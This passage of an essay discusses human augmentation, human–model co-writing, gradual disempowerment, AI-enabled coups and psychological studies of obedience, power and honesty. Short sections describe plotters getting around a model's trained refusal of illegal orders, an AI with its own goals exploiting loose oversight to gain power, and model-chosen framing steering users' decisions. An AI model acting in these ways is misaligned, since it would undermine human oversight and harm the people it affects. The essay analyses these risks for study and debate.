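Bostrom says the 990 might survive indefinitely as a shrinking minority, or they might run out of resources and die. He doesn't predict either outcome. Bundles of skills about the size of a human mind might turn out to be the most efficient, and then minds like ours would keep a place. He claims only that past progress is a poor reason for confidence.

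Bostrom thinks that if selection favours minds without the things people value, the only remedy is to control evolution through a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. That would stop the competition by removing the balance of power, so the outcome would depend on the values of whoever controlled the singleton.

### Starting from a human mind

Augmentation is a more deliberate attempt to use human motives, since it would start from a mind that already has them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists it last among four ways to choose a superintelligence's motives, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) discusses all four. In the other three, developers could program rules in directly, confine the system's ambitions to a narrow job such as answering questions, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want after long thought. With augmentation,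 nobody would have to write human values down, the step that supporters of the value-fragility argument consider so dangerous.

Enhancement may magnify a person's existing flaws. Florence Nightingale might be a good candidate and Hitler would be a terrible one, but most people would be harder to judge because few have ever held enough power for their worst traits to matter.

The process could also corrupt someone who started out benevolent. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* gives the example of a superintelligent person who becomes an anti-natalist, believing it wrong to bring people into existence, and decides that human annihilation would be the best outcome. The test for value corruption is whether a person would approve of the change after careful reflection. The enhanced person has reflected more carefully than anyone and approves. The unenhanced person would presumably be horrified,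 but she can't follow the reasoning. The test can't be applied until someone decides which of the two has to do the reflecting.

Despite these problems, augmentation has gained supporters as progress in AI has made people less hopeful about aligning it in time. Yudkowsky has come to favour making some people much more intelligent so that they can solve the alignment problem. niplav is on balance sceptical of brain implants for this purpose, but lists several points in favour. Someone who could hold eleven items in mind instead of seven might follow arguments that are now too complicated. Human minds running on fast computers would mostly share human values, and they could do years of safety research in much less time. niplav also thinks a faithful emulation of a person would be far more trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions than an AI that had merely learned to imitate one, because the emulation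 would reproduce the mechanisms that caused the person's behaviour and not just the behaviour in the training data.

This case is most convincing for small enhancements. If a genetic method produced a few thousand people as intelligent as the best living scientists, the situation would be fairly familiar, because such people already exist and others have some experience of how they behave. But the children would need about two decades to grow up, so the plan depends on a long pause in AI development. Faster methods, such as uploading, take the mind much further from any known human mind.

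Intelligence also may not be what people lack. niplav notes that the researchers building dangerous AI are already very intelligent. If the missing quality is closer to wisdom, implants that improve only intelligence will speed up the dangerous work along with the safety work. The enhanced people may also be unable to cope with what they discover, or may be corrupted by power. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a similar concern about uploading a research team and running it faster than everyone else. The team might avoid trading safety for speed, but it would hold tremendous power and need to be extremely trustworthy.

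### Steering a language model

*Cyborgism*, which began as a plan for alignment research, aims to get some of these benefits without a brain implant. A person writes together with a language model trained only to predict text, not to pursue goals. The software shows several possible continuations as branches of a tree. The person picks one, edits it or goes back to an earlier fork, and the model continues from there. On this view, the model supplies ideas but only the person decides where the text goes.

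One sympathetic reader objected that steering also happens inside the text the model generates. Suppose the software offers four continuations of a hundred words each. Choosing one conveys two bits of information, the equivalent of answering two yes-or-no questions. The hundred words contain several hundred bits, by common estimates of how predictable English is. The model has therefore determined most of the details, including which four directions the person can choose from.

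Some bits matter much more than others, so counting them doesn't show who is in control. A judge's verdict of guilty or not guilty, for example, is a single bit. The person can also reject all four continuations and write something else. But she can only correct a bias she notices, and if all four share a framing, she may take it for the natural way to see the problem. Another commenter predicted that a human-model pair might develop goals that neither part started with.

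Users' experiences suggest that the boundary between person and model does blur. One user said that the barrier between his thoughts and the generated text disappeared, much as a player stops noticing the game controller, and that this left him vulnerable to hurtful things the characters said. Another had never felt more like themselves than when writing with a model. Seeing many branches of the text at once helped a third user keep some distance, because each one looked arbitrary. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, and nobody compared what they wrote with what they would have written alone.

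Speed is a more serious threat to this kind of hybrid. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. Suppose a project takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human judgement. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, its work takes about five and a half minutes and the whole project about 65. The person's share of the time rises from 10% to about 92%. Further improvements to the machine barely help, so a manager who wants more speed has to cut the hour of human judgement.

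Supporters of cyborgism accepted that fully automated systems would eventually outcompete it, and hoped to keep people involved for as long as possible. The agents in wide use today are already far from the original idea. Developers train them to complete tasks, so the person may no longer be the only part of the hybrid with anything like a goal.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A whole institution can face the same pressure as a single project. In early 2025 Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described how people might lose control of society without any AI seizing it, a process they called *gradual disempowerment*. They start from the observation that institutions have served people partly because they depended on people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and it needs soldiers and clerks to carry out its orders. Companies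 need staff, and cultures would have died out if they hadn't kept their members alive and productive.

If AI can do the work, each of these needs weakens. Workers lose their wages, and with them their bargaining power. A government funded by taxes on machines has less reason to listen to voters. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, which could make it harder for people to organize. These effects reinforce each other, because a company that has replaced its staff can lobby for laws that suit companies without staff. The human part can lose control of the outcome even if nobody has bad values and every official who hands a task to a cheaper, more accurate machine is acting sensibly. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

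People can depend on machines without being disempowered, because they can delegate decisions and keep the ability to change the rules, as they always have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, similarly argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

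This answer partly assumes what is in dispute. Votes matter when the losers obey the result, and they obey partly because the workers and soldiers they depend on might otherwise stop cooperating. But rights can outlast the bargaining power that created them. Hanson compares people in an AI economy to pensioners, who keep their property even though younger people could band together and take it. The economic historian Gregory Clark makes a bleaker comparison, to working horses. Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because horses could compete with engines only at a wage too low to pay for their feed.

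Neither the comparison with horses nor the one with pensioners fits well. People start from a much stronger position than horses did, because they own property and can vote. But pensioners are safe partly because younger people love some of them and expect to become pensioners themselves. That second reason doesn't apply to machines, or to owners of machines who never expect to need a wage.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, organized resistance and changes in public opinion. History makes it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He is probably right that the process would not be smooth. But resistance has often worked through strikes, which put little pressure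 on an employer that has no staff. People therefore have far more leverage if they resist while others still need their labour. Jedlička also expects major conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, so his alternative is less gradual but not obviously safer.

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people own the capital. All income would go to human owners if AIs earn no wages, and governments could tax any wages AIs do earn. Consumers would still influence culture through what they choose to pay for. With aligned AI, the few dozen people who lead the main countries and AI companies would have truthful advisers warning them that they were about to lose control, and they would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. The essay's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is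 about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

Defenders of the original argument replied that calling AI "aligned" doesn't specify whom it is aligned with. They argued that companies and states will build most AI, so it will mostly be aligned with those institutions, whose interests match people's less closely than they seem to. One defender illustrated the role of competition with two teams of people and AIs. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expects it to be Team A, with an AI running it.

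A critic replied that keeping people in charge need not put a team at much of a disadvantage. Team B's AI can gather power in exactly the way A's does, then defer to its people about how to use it. The only delay comes from aligning the AI in the first place. Suppose that alignment delays B by a month and works half the time, and that without the delay B would be equally likely to finish anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. B finishes first only if it would otherwise have been more than a month ahead, which has a probability of one third. The probability that B's people win and remain in control is therefore one sixth, compared with one half if alignment took no time and always worked.

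The disagreement is mostly about whether that month of checking is needed only once, and nobody has good evidence on this yet. If each new generation of AI needs another month, a team that always checks will fall behind, and the defender's prediction looks right. The critic's prediction looks right if aligned AIs can align their successors with little extra time or effort.

Even if the critics are right that some humans will keep control, most people would find little comfort in it, because those humans would be a small number of owners, executives and officials. The result might reflect human values in the sense that a few people chose it, but everyone else's values would count only as far as those few allowed.

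### Seizing power without accomplices

A small group could also take power deliberately. Anyone planning a coup has so far needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep the offices running and technicians to control communications. Some of these people may refuse or leak the plan, as some have in the past. AI could do their jobs instead. A head of state might deploy systems that obey him personally, or an engineer might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. A company could also use a temporary lead in AI for hacking and planning.

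If a plot needs 500 helpers and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. With ten helpers, it is about 90%. Real helpers don't act independently, since fear keeps many quiet and one refusal can encourage others, but needing fewer people still helps the plotters.

Copies of a single AI model are even less independent of one another than people are. If developers have trained the model to refuse illegal orders, nearly every copy will refuse, and the plotters may be worse off than with human helpers. But if the plotters find a way around that training, nearly every copy will obey. The ability to refuse may therefore survive, but it moves from many individuals to the few people who decide how to train the model.

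Sceptics can also point out that governments and rival companies will have AI of their own, but this objection fails if one group has a large enough lead. They can add that a coup needs soldiers and voters to accept it afterwards, though this objection weakens as more of the army is automated. The plotters also might not keep the power they seize. They would have to give their AI great freedom of action with few people to check on it, which would give an AI with its own goals an ideal opportunity to pursue them. This risk makes a coup less attractive to a careful plotter without making it any safer for other people.

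### What devices and drugs have done to patients

Clinical medicine offers some direct evidence about whether joining a brain to a device changes the person. *Deep brain stimulation* sends signals into the brain, whereas an implant that moves a cursor only reads signals from it. A surgeon places electrodes deep inside the brain and connects them to a device like a pacemaker. Doctors use the treatment mainly for Parkinson's disease, when drugs no longer control the tremor and stiffness or have intolerable side effects. The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, where the circuit that controls movement runs close to others involved in emotion and restraint, so side effects on behavior are plausible.

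Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes patients' personalities. In 2018 Frédéric Gilbert and two colleagues described the talk of personality change as a bubble that might need deflating. They searched more than 1,500 articles and found only 64 with first-hand data on patients, of which 43 (67%) did not support a direct link between stimulation and changes in personality or sense of self. Critics objected that this count lumps very different studies together. A report on one patient can show that a change is possible but not how common it is, and a study of averages can miss changes if some patients become more impulsive and others less. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, by Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, takes the middle position that claims of personality change are exaggerated but not baseless.

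Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed questionnaire and interview studies. They found little evidence that broad traits such as extraversion change after the operation. Patients fairly consistently reported progress towards their own goals in work, leisure and relationships. But most studies were too small to detect anything except strong effects, and only one was a randomized trial. The review is therefore good evidence that the typical patient doesn't change dramatically, but only weak evidence about modest or uncommon changes.

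In interviews for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and family carers described impulsiveness, irritability, euphoria or selfishness after the stimulation surgery. Some of these changes faded within months and others lasted. It is hard to tell what caused them, because Parkinson's disease itself affects brain regions involved in judgement and emotion, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* emphasizes. Successful stimulation also lets doctors reduce the patient's drugs, and Wilt and colleagues note that this reduction can cause apathy.

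The evidence that the drugs themselves alter conduct is much stronger. Many patients take dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine, and some then develop *impulse-control disorders*, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. The psychiatrist Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues examined 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one of these disorders in 17% of those taking an agonist and 7% of the others. In a French study that followed patients over time, about half of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with about 12% of those who never had. The disorders tended to fade after patients stopped the drug. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, but the size of the difference and the recovery after stopping make a causal effect very likely.

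Some of these patients had been careful with money all their lives and then gambled away their savings while still believing that gambling was foolish. A drug can evidently change how people act without first changing what they say they value, so asking people whether their values are intact may not reveal the problem.

In psychiatry, changing the person may be the purpose of the treatment. *Becoming more oneself?* reports interviews with 18 patients who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and its title reflects the possibility of being more oneself with the device on. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* cites two researchers who consider the treatment a failure if the personality stays the same. Specialists disagree on how common the changes are. In one set of interviews, one researcher called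 them rare, while another estimated that they occur in at least half of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Part of the difficulty is that personality has no single accepted definition, as the review *Deep Brain Stimulation* points out.

A better definition would still leave open whose approval counts. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease who became manic when his stimulator was on and was bedridden when it was off. They asked him to choose between the two with the device off, when he was competent to decide. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His case is easier than that of the superintelligent anti-natalist, because doctors could switch the device off and consult the original person. Someone who had spent years growing into a brain extension might have no earlier state to return to.

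Stimulation can also affect moral judgement directly. The psychologist Liane Young and her colleagues used magnetic pulses from outside the skull to disrupt a region above the right ear that helps people think about what others believe. Volunteers then judged stories such as one in which a woman puts sugar in a friend's coffee, thinking it is poison. They rated failed attempts at harm as more acceptable than they did after pulses to a nearby region. The groups were small and the effect was temporary, so it is unclear how far or for how long a device could shift someone's moral judgement.

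## Laboratory experiments on obedience, power and honesty

Instructions from another person are sometimes enough to make people act against their values, without a drug or an electrode. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on this, and on what people do when they have power over others or could cheat unseen.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram reported that 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, came to Yale University for what they thought was a memory study. They included postal clerks, teachers and labourers, and each received $4.50 for turning up. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter, a stern man in a grey coat, had the learner strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist.

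The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and had to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time. The generator had 30 switches, with labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX" at 450 volts. The only real shock was a 45-volt sample that the teacher received beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused after the fourth could stop.

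Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict how 100 Americans would behave in this situation. On average they expected about one to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 (65%) did, and nobody stopped before 300. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, and one had such a violent fit of nervous laughter that the session had to end. Like the patients who gambled while believing it foolish, the men did things they plainly didn't want to do.

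Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment in 1961 and 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed, but the rate varied widely between versions.

| Version | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, protests aloud | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
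| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

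In the last row, the men could choose the shock level, and almost all of them kept it below the maximum. This makes it hard to argue that they secretly enjoyed hurting people. Their restraint depended on seeing the victim, on the experimenter being absent, or on others refusing with them. A person who works mainly with AI agents may have none of these conditions. The version in which someone else gave the shocks also resembles delegating to a machine, although the delegate was human.

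The groups were small, and Milgram ran the versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. A result of 26 out of 40 (65%) is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 78%. The difference between 65% and 10% is too large for that uncertainty to explain, but smaller differences are less certain. For example, textbooks often mention that obedience fell to 47.5% when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office, but the pooled analysis found no reliable effect of the setting.

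### Replications

Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure. The psychologist Jerry Burger got permission in the 2000s by stopping at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's comparable version, 79% of those who went past that point continued to the end. In Burger's study, 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with Milgram's 82.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Burger also screened out people who might find the experience too distressing and told the rest repeatedly that they could leave.

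FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* notes that, unlike Milgram's participants, Burger's obeyed about as often after watching someone else refuse. Burger used a single refuser who stopped at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to be released, whereas Milgram used two who stopped later. One early refusal may be too weak an example. Either way, the evidence that seeing peers refuse helps people refuse is less secure than the 10% in the table suggests.

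Burger's results also can't show how people today would behave at higher voltages, where the conflict was worst. Elms (2009), Milgram's former research assistant, questioned how far the study was a replication at all. The same doubt applies to a Polish experiment by Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues, *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017). PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated* reports that 90% of the 80 participants continued to the maximum, which was only 150 volts. More participants refused when the learner was a woman, though Grzyb warned in a statement released by SPSP, an American society of psychologists, that the sample was too small for strong conclusions. The early part of Milgram's procedure therefore seems to work much as it did in 1961, in Poland as well as the United States. The evidence for the later part is older and comes from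 the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers in West Germany, Australia, Jordan and Austria ran their own versions up to Milgram's maximum. Many of their participants also went all the way.

### Did participants believe the shocks were real?

Milgram thought that nearly all of his subjects believed the shocks were real. When he asked them how painful the last shocks had been, on a scale up to 14, the average answer was 13.4. But in a questionnaire he sent out later, only 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and another 24% said they'd had some doubts but thought they probably were.

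Gina Perry, an Australian writer, has done the most to reopen the question. According to Brannigan, she spent four years on the Yale archive and listened to 140 recordings of the sessions, in which she heard the experimenter go well beyond his four phrases when people tried to stop. With Brannigan and two others, she then published *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, which uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. The analysis shows that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave milder shocks on average than those who had doubts. In an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded just after the sessions, most of the obedient participants justified themselves by saying they believed the learner wasn't really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's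 experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

Participants' reports that they doubted the shocks were real are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were made afterwards. People who had gone up to 450 volts while a stranger screamed had good reason to remember having doubts. But the visible distress that Milgram relied on doesn't prove that participants believed the shocks were real either. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), people gave shocks to a computer-generated woman. They all knew that she wasn't real, but those who could see and hear her still showed signs of stress.

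Using real shocks deals with the problem better. In Le and Caspar's *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, 70 people in Belgium took turns giving each other mildly painful shocks to the hand. Each had felt the shocks and could watch the other person's muscles twitch on a screen. The experimenter ordered a shock in 64 of the 96 rounds, and 50 participants refused more than five of these orders. Refusing was easier than in Milgram's laboratory because nobody pressed them to continue, but obeying was easier too, because the harm was small and the victim had agreed to it. So some refusal is common when people know that the pain is real, but the experiment doesn't show what they would do if the harm were severe.

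### Why people obeyed

Milgram thought people obey orders because they enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments and hand responsibility to the person in charge. Caspar has revived a version of this idea, partly because people in her experiments feel less responsible when they act on orders. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* points out that Milgram's version can't explain why some participants refused in exactly the same situation.

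Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, proposed almost the opposite, that people continue because they identify with the experimenter and think the science is worthwhile. On their account of *engaged followership*, obedience is a kind of misplaced commitment, and people would refuse an authority whose cause they didn't share.

Tests of this have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told people that an unpleasant online task would advance either neuroscience or social science, on the assumption that people see neuroscience as more scientific. Participants in the neuroscience group kept going longer in two studies but not in a third. Le and Caspar measured how strongly people identified with the experimenter and found no effect on how often they refused.

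The recordings don't fit the theory well either. In *Please continue*, Kaposi (2021) examined 140 sessions and found that the experimenter hardly ever tried to inspire anyone. He said "Please continue" nearly three times as often as the other three phrases combined, and it almost always worked. When he tried to argue, participants tended to quit. Kaposi thinks the phrase worked so well because the experimenter was ignoring whatever the participant had just said.

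In a newer analysis, Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked whether participants kept to the rules of the supposed memory test. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes the results for 136 sessions. Each shock was meant to be part of a five-step sequence, which included reading the question and announcing the voltage. None of the fully obedient participants followed the full sequence every time. They broke the rules in 48.4% of their sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming, so he couldn't hear it. Those who eventually refused had broken the rules in 30.6% of theirs.

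People who cared about the science would presumably have tried to keep the test valid. But part of the gap in rule-breaking between obedient participants and those who quit may exist only because rule-breaking increased as the protests got worse, and those who quit missed the later stages. The obedient participants may also have been rushing to get through an unbearable hour. If so, they continued because they couldn't find a way to stop, not because they believed in the task or felt relieved of responsibility for it.

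### The prison studies

The Stanford prison experiment seemed to show that a position of power can corrupt people without any orders. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly divided 24 young men into guards and prisoners and put them in a mock prison in a university basement. The University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* recounts that guards were tormenting prisoners by the second day and that Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study on the sixth. He concluded that the role itself had made ordinary people cruel.

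Le Texier (2019) examined the archive of the Stanford Prison Experiment and interviewed 15 of the participants. He found strong *demand characteristics*, cues that reveal what the researcher hopes to see. The guards had guidance on how to play their role. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* describes an 18-minute recording in which the "warden", a student on Zimbardo's team, urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes from the tapes that assigning people the role of guard did not by itself make them cruel.

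The abuse still happened, but people in charge had first encouraged it in the name of research. The study therefore resembles a loosely controlled version of Milgram's experiment and provides little evidence about the effect of power alone.

Haslam and Reicher ran another mock prison with the BBC in 2001 and let the guards decide how to behave. The guards were uncomfortable with their power and never united, but the prisoners did, and on the sixth day they overthrew the system. Everyone then set up a commune as equals, but within two days it was failing, and some of the men were planning a harsher regime with themselves in charge. The researchers then stopped the study.

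A critic points out in *Replication and the Establishment of Scientific Truth* that this study bore little resemblance to Zimbardo's. The men also knew that they would be on television. The more basic limitation is that the members of a group influence each other, so each prison counts as a single observation, however many people are in it. Two prisons are enough to show that guards don't always turn cruel, but too few to estimate how often they do.

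### Power over other people's pay

Economic games give a cleaner test because researchers can run many groups and pay real money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made some participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could choose a division that was good for the group, or take more for themselves and reduce the total. In a first study with 478 people, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from.

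The second study, with 240 people, followed leaders over time and measured their personalities and hormones. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone. Leaders who scored well on honesty started out less corrupt, but this did not protect them from the effect of power. The result suggests that choosing honest people may not solve the problem, although it is only one experiment. The testosterone result needs even more caution, because it takes a very large sample to show that power affects some people more than others. Mead et al. (2018) also connect testosterone with the misuse of power, but stress that not everyone misuses power.

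These experiments can't fully separate a change in the leader's values from a change in temptation. A leader with more ways to take money may take more of it without any change in values. The result for the followers is the same, but the remedy is different, because taking away those options removes the temptation but may not restore corrupted values.

Other findings about power have not replicated well. In 2010, a study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone and made people take more risks. A 2015 replication with 200 people found only that the pose made them feel more powerful. Many other studies create a sense of power by asking people to write for a few minutes about a time when they had it, which probably tells us little about running a company. The games deserve more weight because the leaders actually controlled other people's money, though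 only for about an hour.

### Honesty when nobody is checking

There is more evidence on honesty, and it is much more encouraging. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and receives more money for reporting a higher number. Researchers cannot tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If the die pays between $1 and $6, honest reports would average $3.50 and a group of complete liars would average $6, but real groups average about $4.10. Raising the maximum payment from about ten cents to $50 made hardly any difference. The average includes people who never lie, people who exaggerate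 a little and people who always claim the maximum. A separate synthesis of 565 experiments by Philipp Gerlach and colleagues found that the amount of cheating depends on the task and on the person, so the three-quarters figure does not apply to every task or group.

The lost-wallet study tested honesty outside the laboratory. Alain Cohn and three colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 40 countries. The assistants told staff they had found the wallets in the street. Each wallet was a clear plastic case with an email address inside. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time if the wallet held no money and 51% of the time if it held about $13. In three countries the researchers also tried about $94, and the rate rose to 72%.

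People seem to have cared about the owner and disliked the thought of being a thief, which feels worse when there is more to steal. The study undercounted honesty in some places. When another team repeated it in China, many employees who never sent an email had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect.

Across many cultures, most people behave fairly decently in small matters when no one is watching. It is less clear that they still do when they can [have a machine lie for them](). Receptionists given a stranger's wallet also know what the right thing to do is, which may not be true of people in other situations.

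### Situation and character

Philosophers have used these experiments to debate whether people have character in the sense that matters for trust. Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued around 2000 that situations predict conduct better than character does, a view called *situationism*. Besides Milgram's work, they relied on experiments such as one from 1973, in which seminary students came across a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who were not in a hurry, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were running late. Doris also cited a study from the 1920s that gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. The correlation between a child's honesty on one kind of test and on another was only about 0.2.

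Harman doubted that character traits in the usual sense exist. Doris accepted that people have narrow traits, so someone might reliably be honest in exams without being honest about money. On either view, a good record in one setting is a poor guide to behavior in a different one. Dai holds a similar position on entirely different grounds.

Defenders of character reply that a trait need not show in a single act. Each of Milgram's participants took part only once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the 14 who refused were kinder people in general. They must have differed in some way from the 26 who obeyed, since both groups faced the same situation. Single acts also depend heavily on luck and mood, whose effects cancel out over many occasions. If two single tests of honesty have a correlation of *r*, the averages of *k* tests of each kind should have a correlation of *kr* / (1 +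 (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.2 and 25 tests of each kind, this gives 0.86. The children who looked inconsistent from one test to the next could still have had quite stable characters.

In 1983 the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer added that the famous situational effects are weaker than they seem. The effect of the victim's closeness in Milgram's experiments and the effect of hurrying at the seminary both correspond to correlations of about 0.4, similar to what a good personality test achieves. But the size of the effect depends on which situations are compared. Comparing the version of Milgram's experiment in which someone else gave the shocks with the one in which participants chose the level gives a correlation of about 0.9.

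Some of the kinds of evidence that situationists favour have also proved unreliable. A well-known study reported that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but 19 laboratories that repeated it together in 2018 found no effect. Another claimed that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. It failed to replicate, and the journal retracted it after outside analysts showed that some of the data were fabricated. Strong pressure from an authority clearly changes what people do, but small nudges often don't, and ordinary honesty varies less with the situation than a committed situationist would expect.

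The defenders of character are probably right that it exists and shows in the long run. Knowing someone's character helps an employer who wants a cashier to be honest over thousands of sales, but it is much less useful for predicting whether someone will refuse a bad order once, because average behavior in easy situations is a poor guide to behavior in a single hard one.

### Pressure and novelty

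Milgram's participants had never been in such a situation, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* mentions a theory that they obeyed because they were surprised, having expected a test of their own memory. But almost everything else was familiar. They knew what a scientist was, what it meant to finish a job they had agreed to do, and that electric shocks hurt. They understood what was good for the learner, but the experiment put them under pressure to ignore it. The same is true of the leaders who took their followers' money. No experiment of this kind has kept the pressure constant and changed only how unfamiliar the situation was, so we can't tell from them how much of the bad behaviour came from novelty.

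The stakes were also small, and the sessions rarely lasted more than an hour or two. Even the mock prisons closed within nine days. A salesman who became dishonest over two years would have looked honest in any of these experiments. The only evidence of what people do when orders continue for years comes from the history of real atrocities.

The experiments show how badly people predict one another's behavior. Psychology students were far too hopeful about Milgram's participants, expecting about 1% to go to the end when 65% did. Members of the public were too cynical about lost wallets. They expected people to return fewer as the money inside increased, but people returned more, which economists didn't foresee either. Both forecasts concerned ordinary people in situations that the forecasters could easily imagine. A person in charge of ten thousand AI agents would be in a new situation that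 nobody can easily imagine.

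## Experiments on moral judgement in unfamiliar cases and under manipulation

People who judge moral dilemmas on paper face little of the pressure that Milgram's participants felt, and nobody pays them to cheat, so researchers can test how stable their judgement is when a case is merely unfamiliar. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. But people judge pulling the switch more harshly if they have considered the push first.

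The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training in philosophy protects people's moral judgements from the effect of the order in which they see cases. In 2012 they gave pairs of dilemmas in different orders to more than 300 philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Some of them had apparently fitted the principle to the answers they had just given.

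In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original experiment, 72% chose the certain option. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same option as one in which 400 people die, only 22% chose it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these issues, were as susceptible to such wording as other academics.

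These effects are real but easy to exaggerate. When 36 groups of participants repeated the disease problem, the effect was about half its original size. Some of it may not be an error, since "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", and the psychologist David Mandel found that the effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly". The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton estimated from earlier studies that a change of framing leaves roughly four out of five moral judgements unchanged. The trolley problem is among the most familiar cases in philosophy, so novelty can't explain why the philosophers wavered. A better explanation is that two strong considerations conflict in it, so small things can change the judgement. An AI that presents options to a person has to choose their order and wording, and in cases like this its choice could decide the person's answer.

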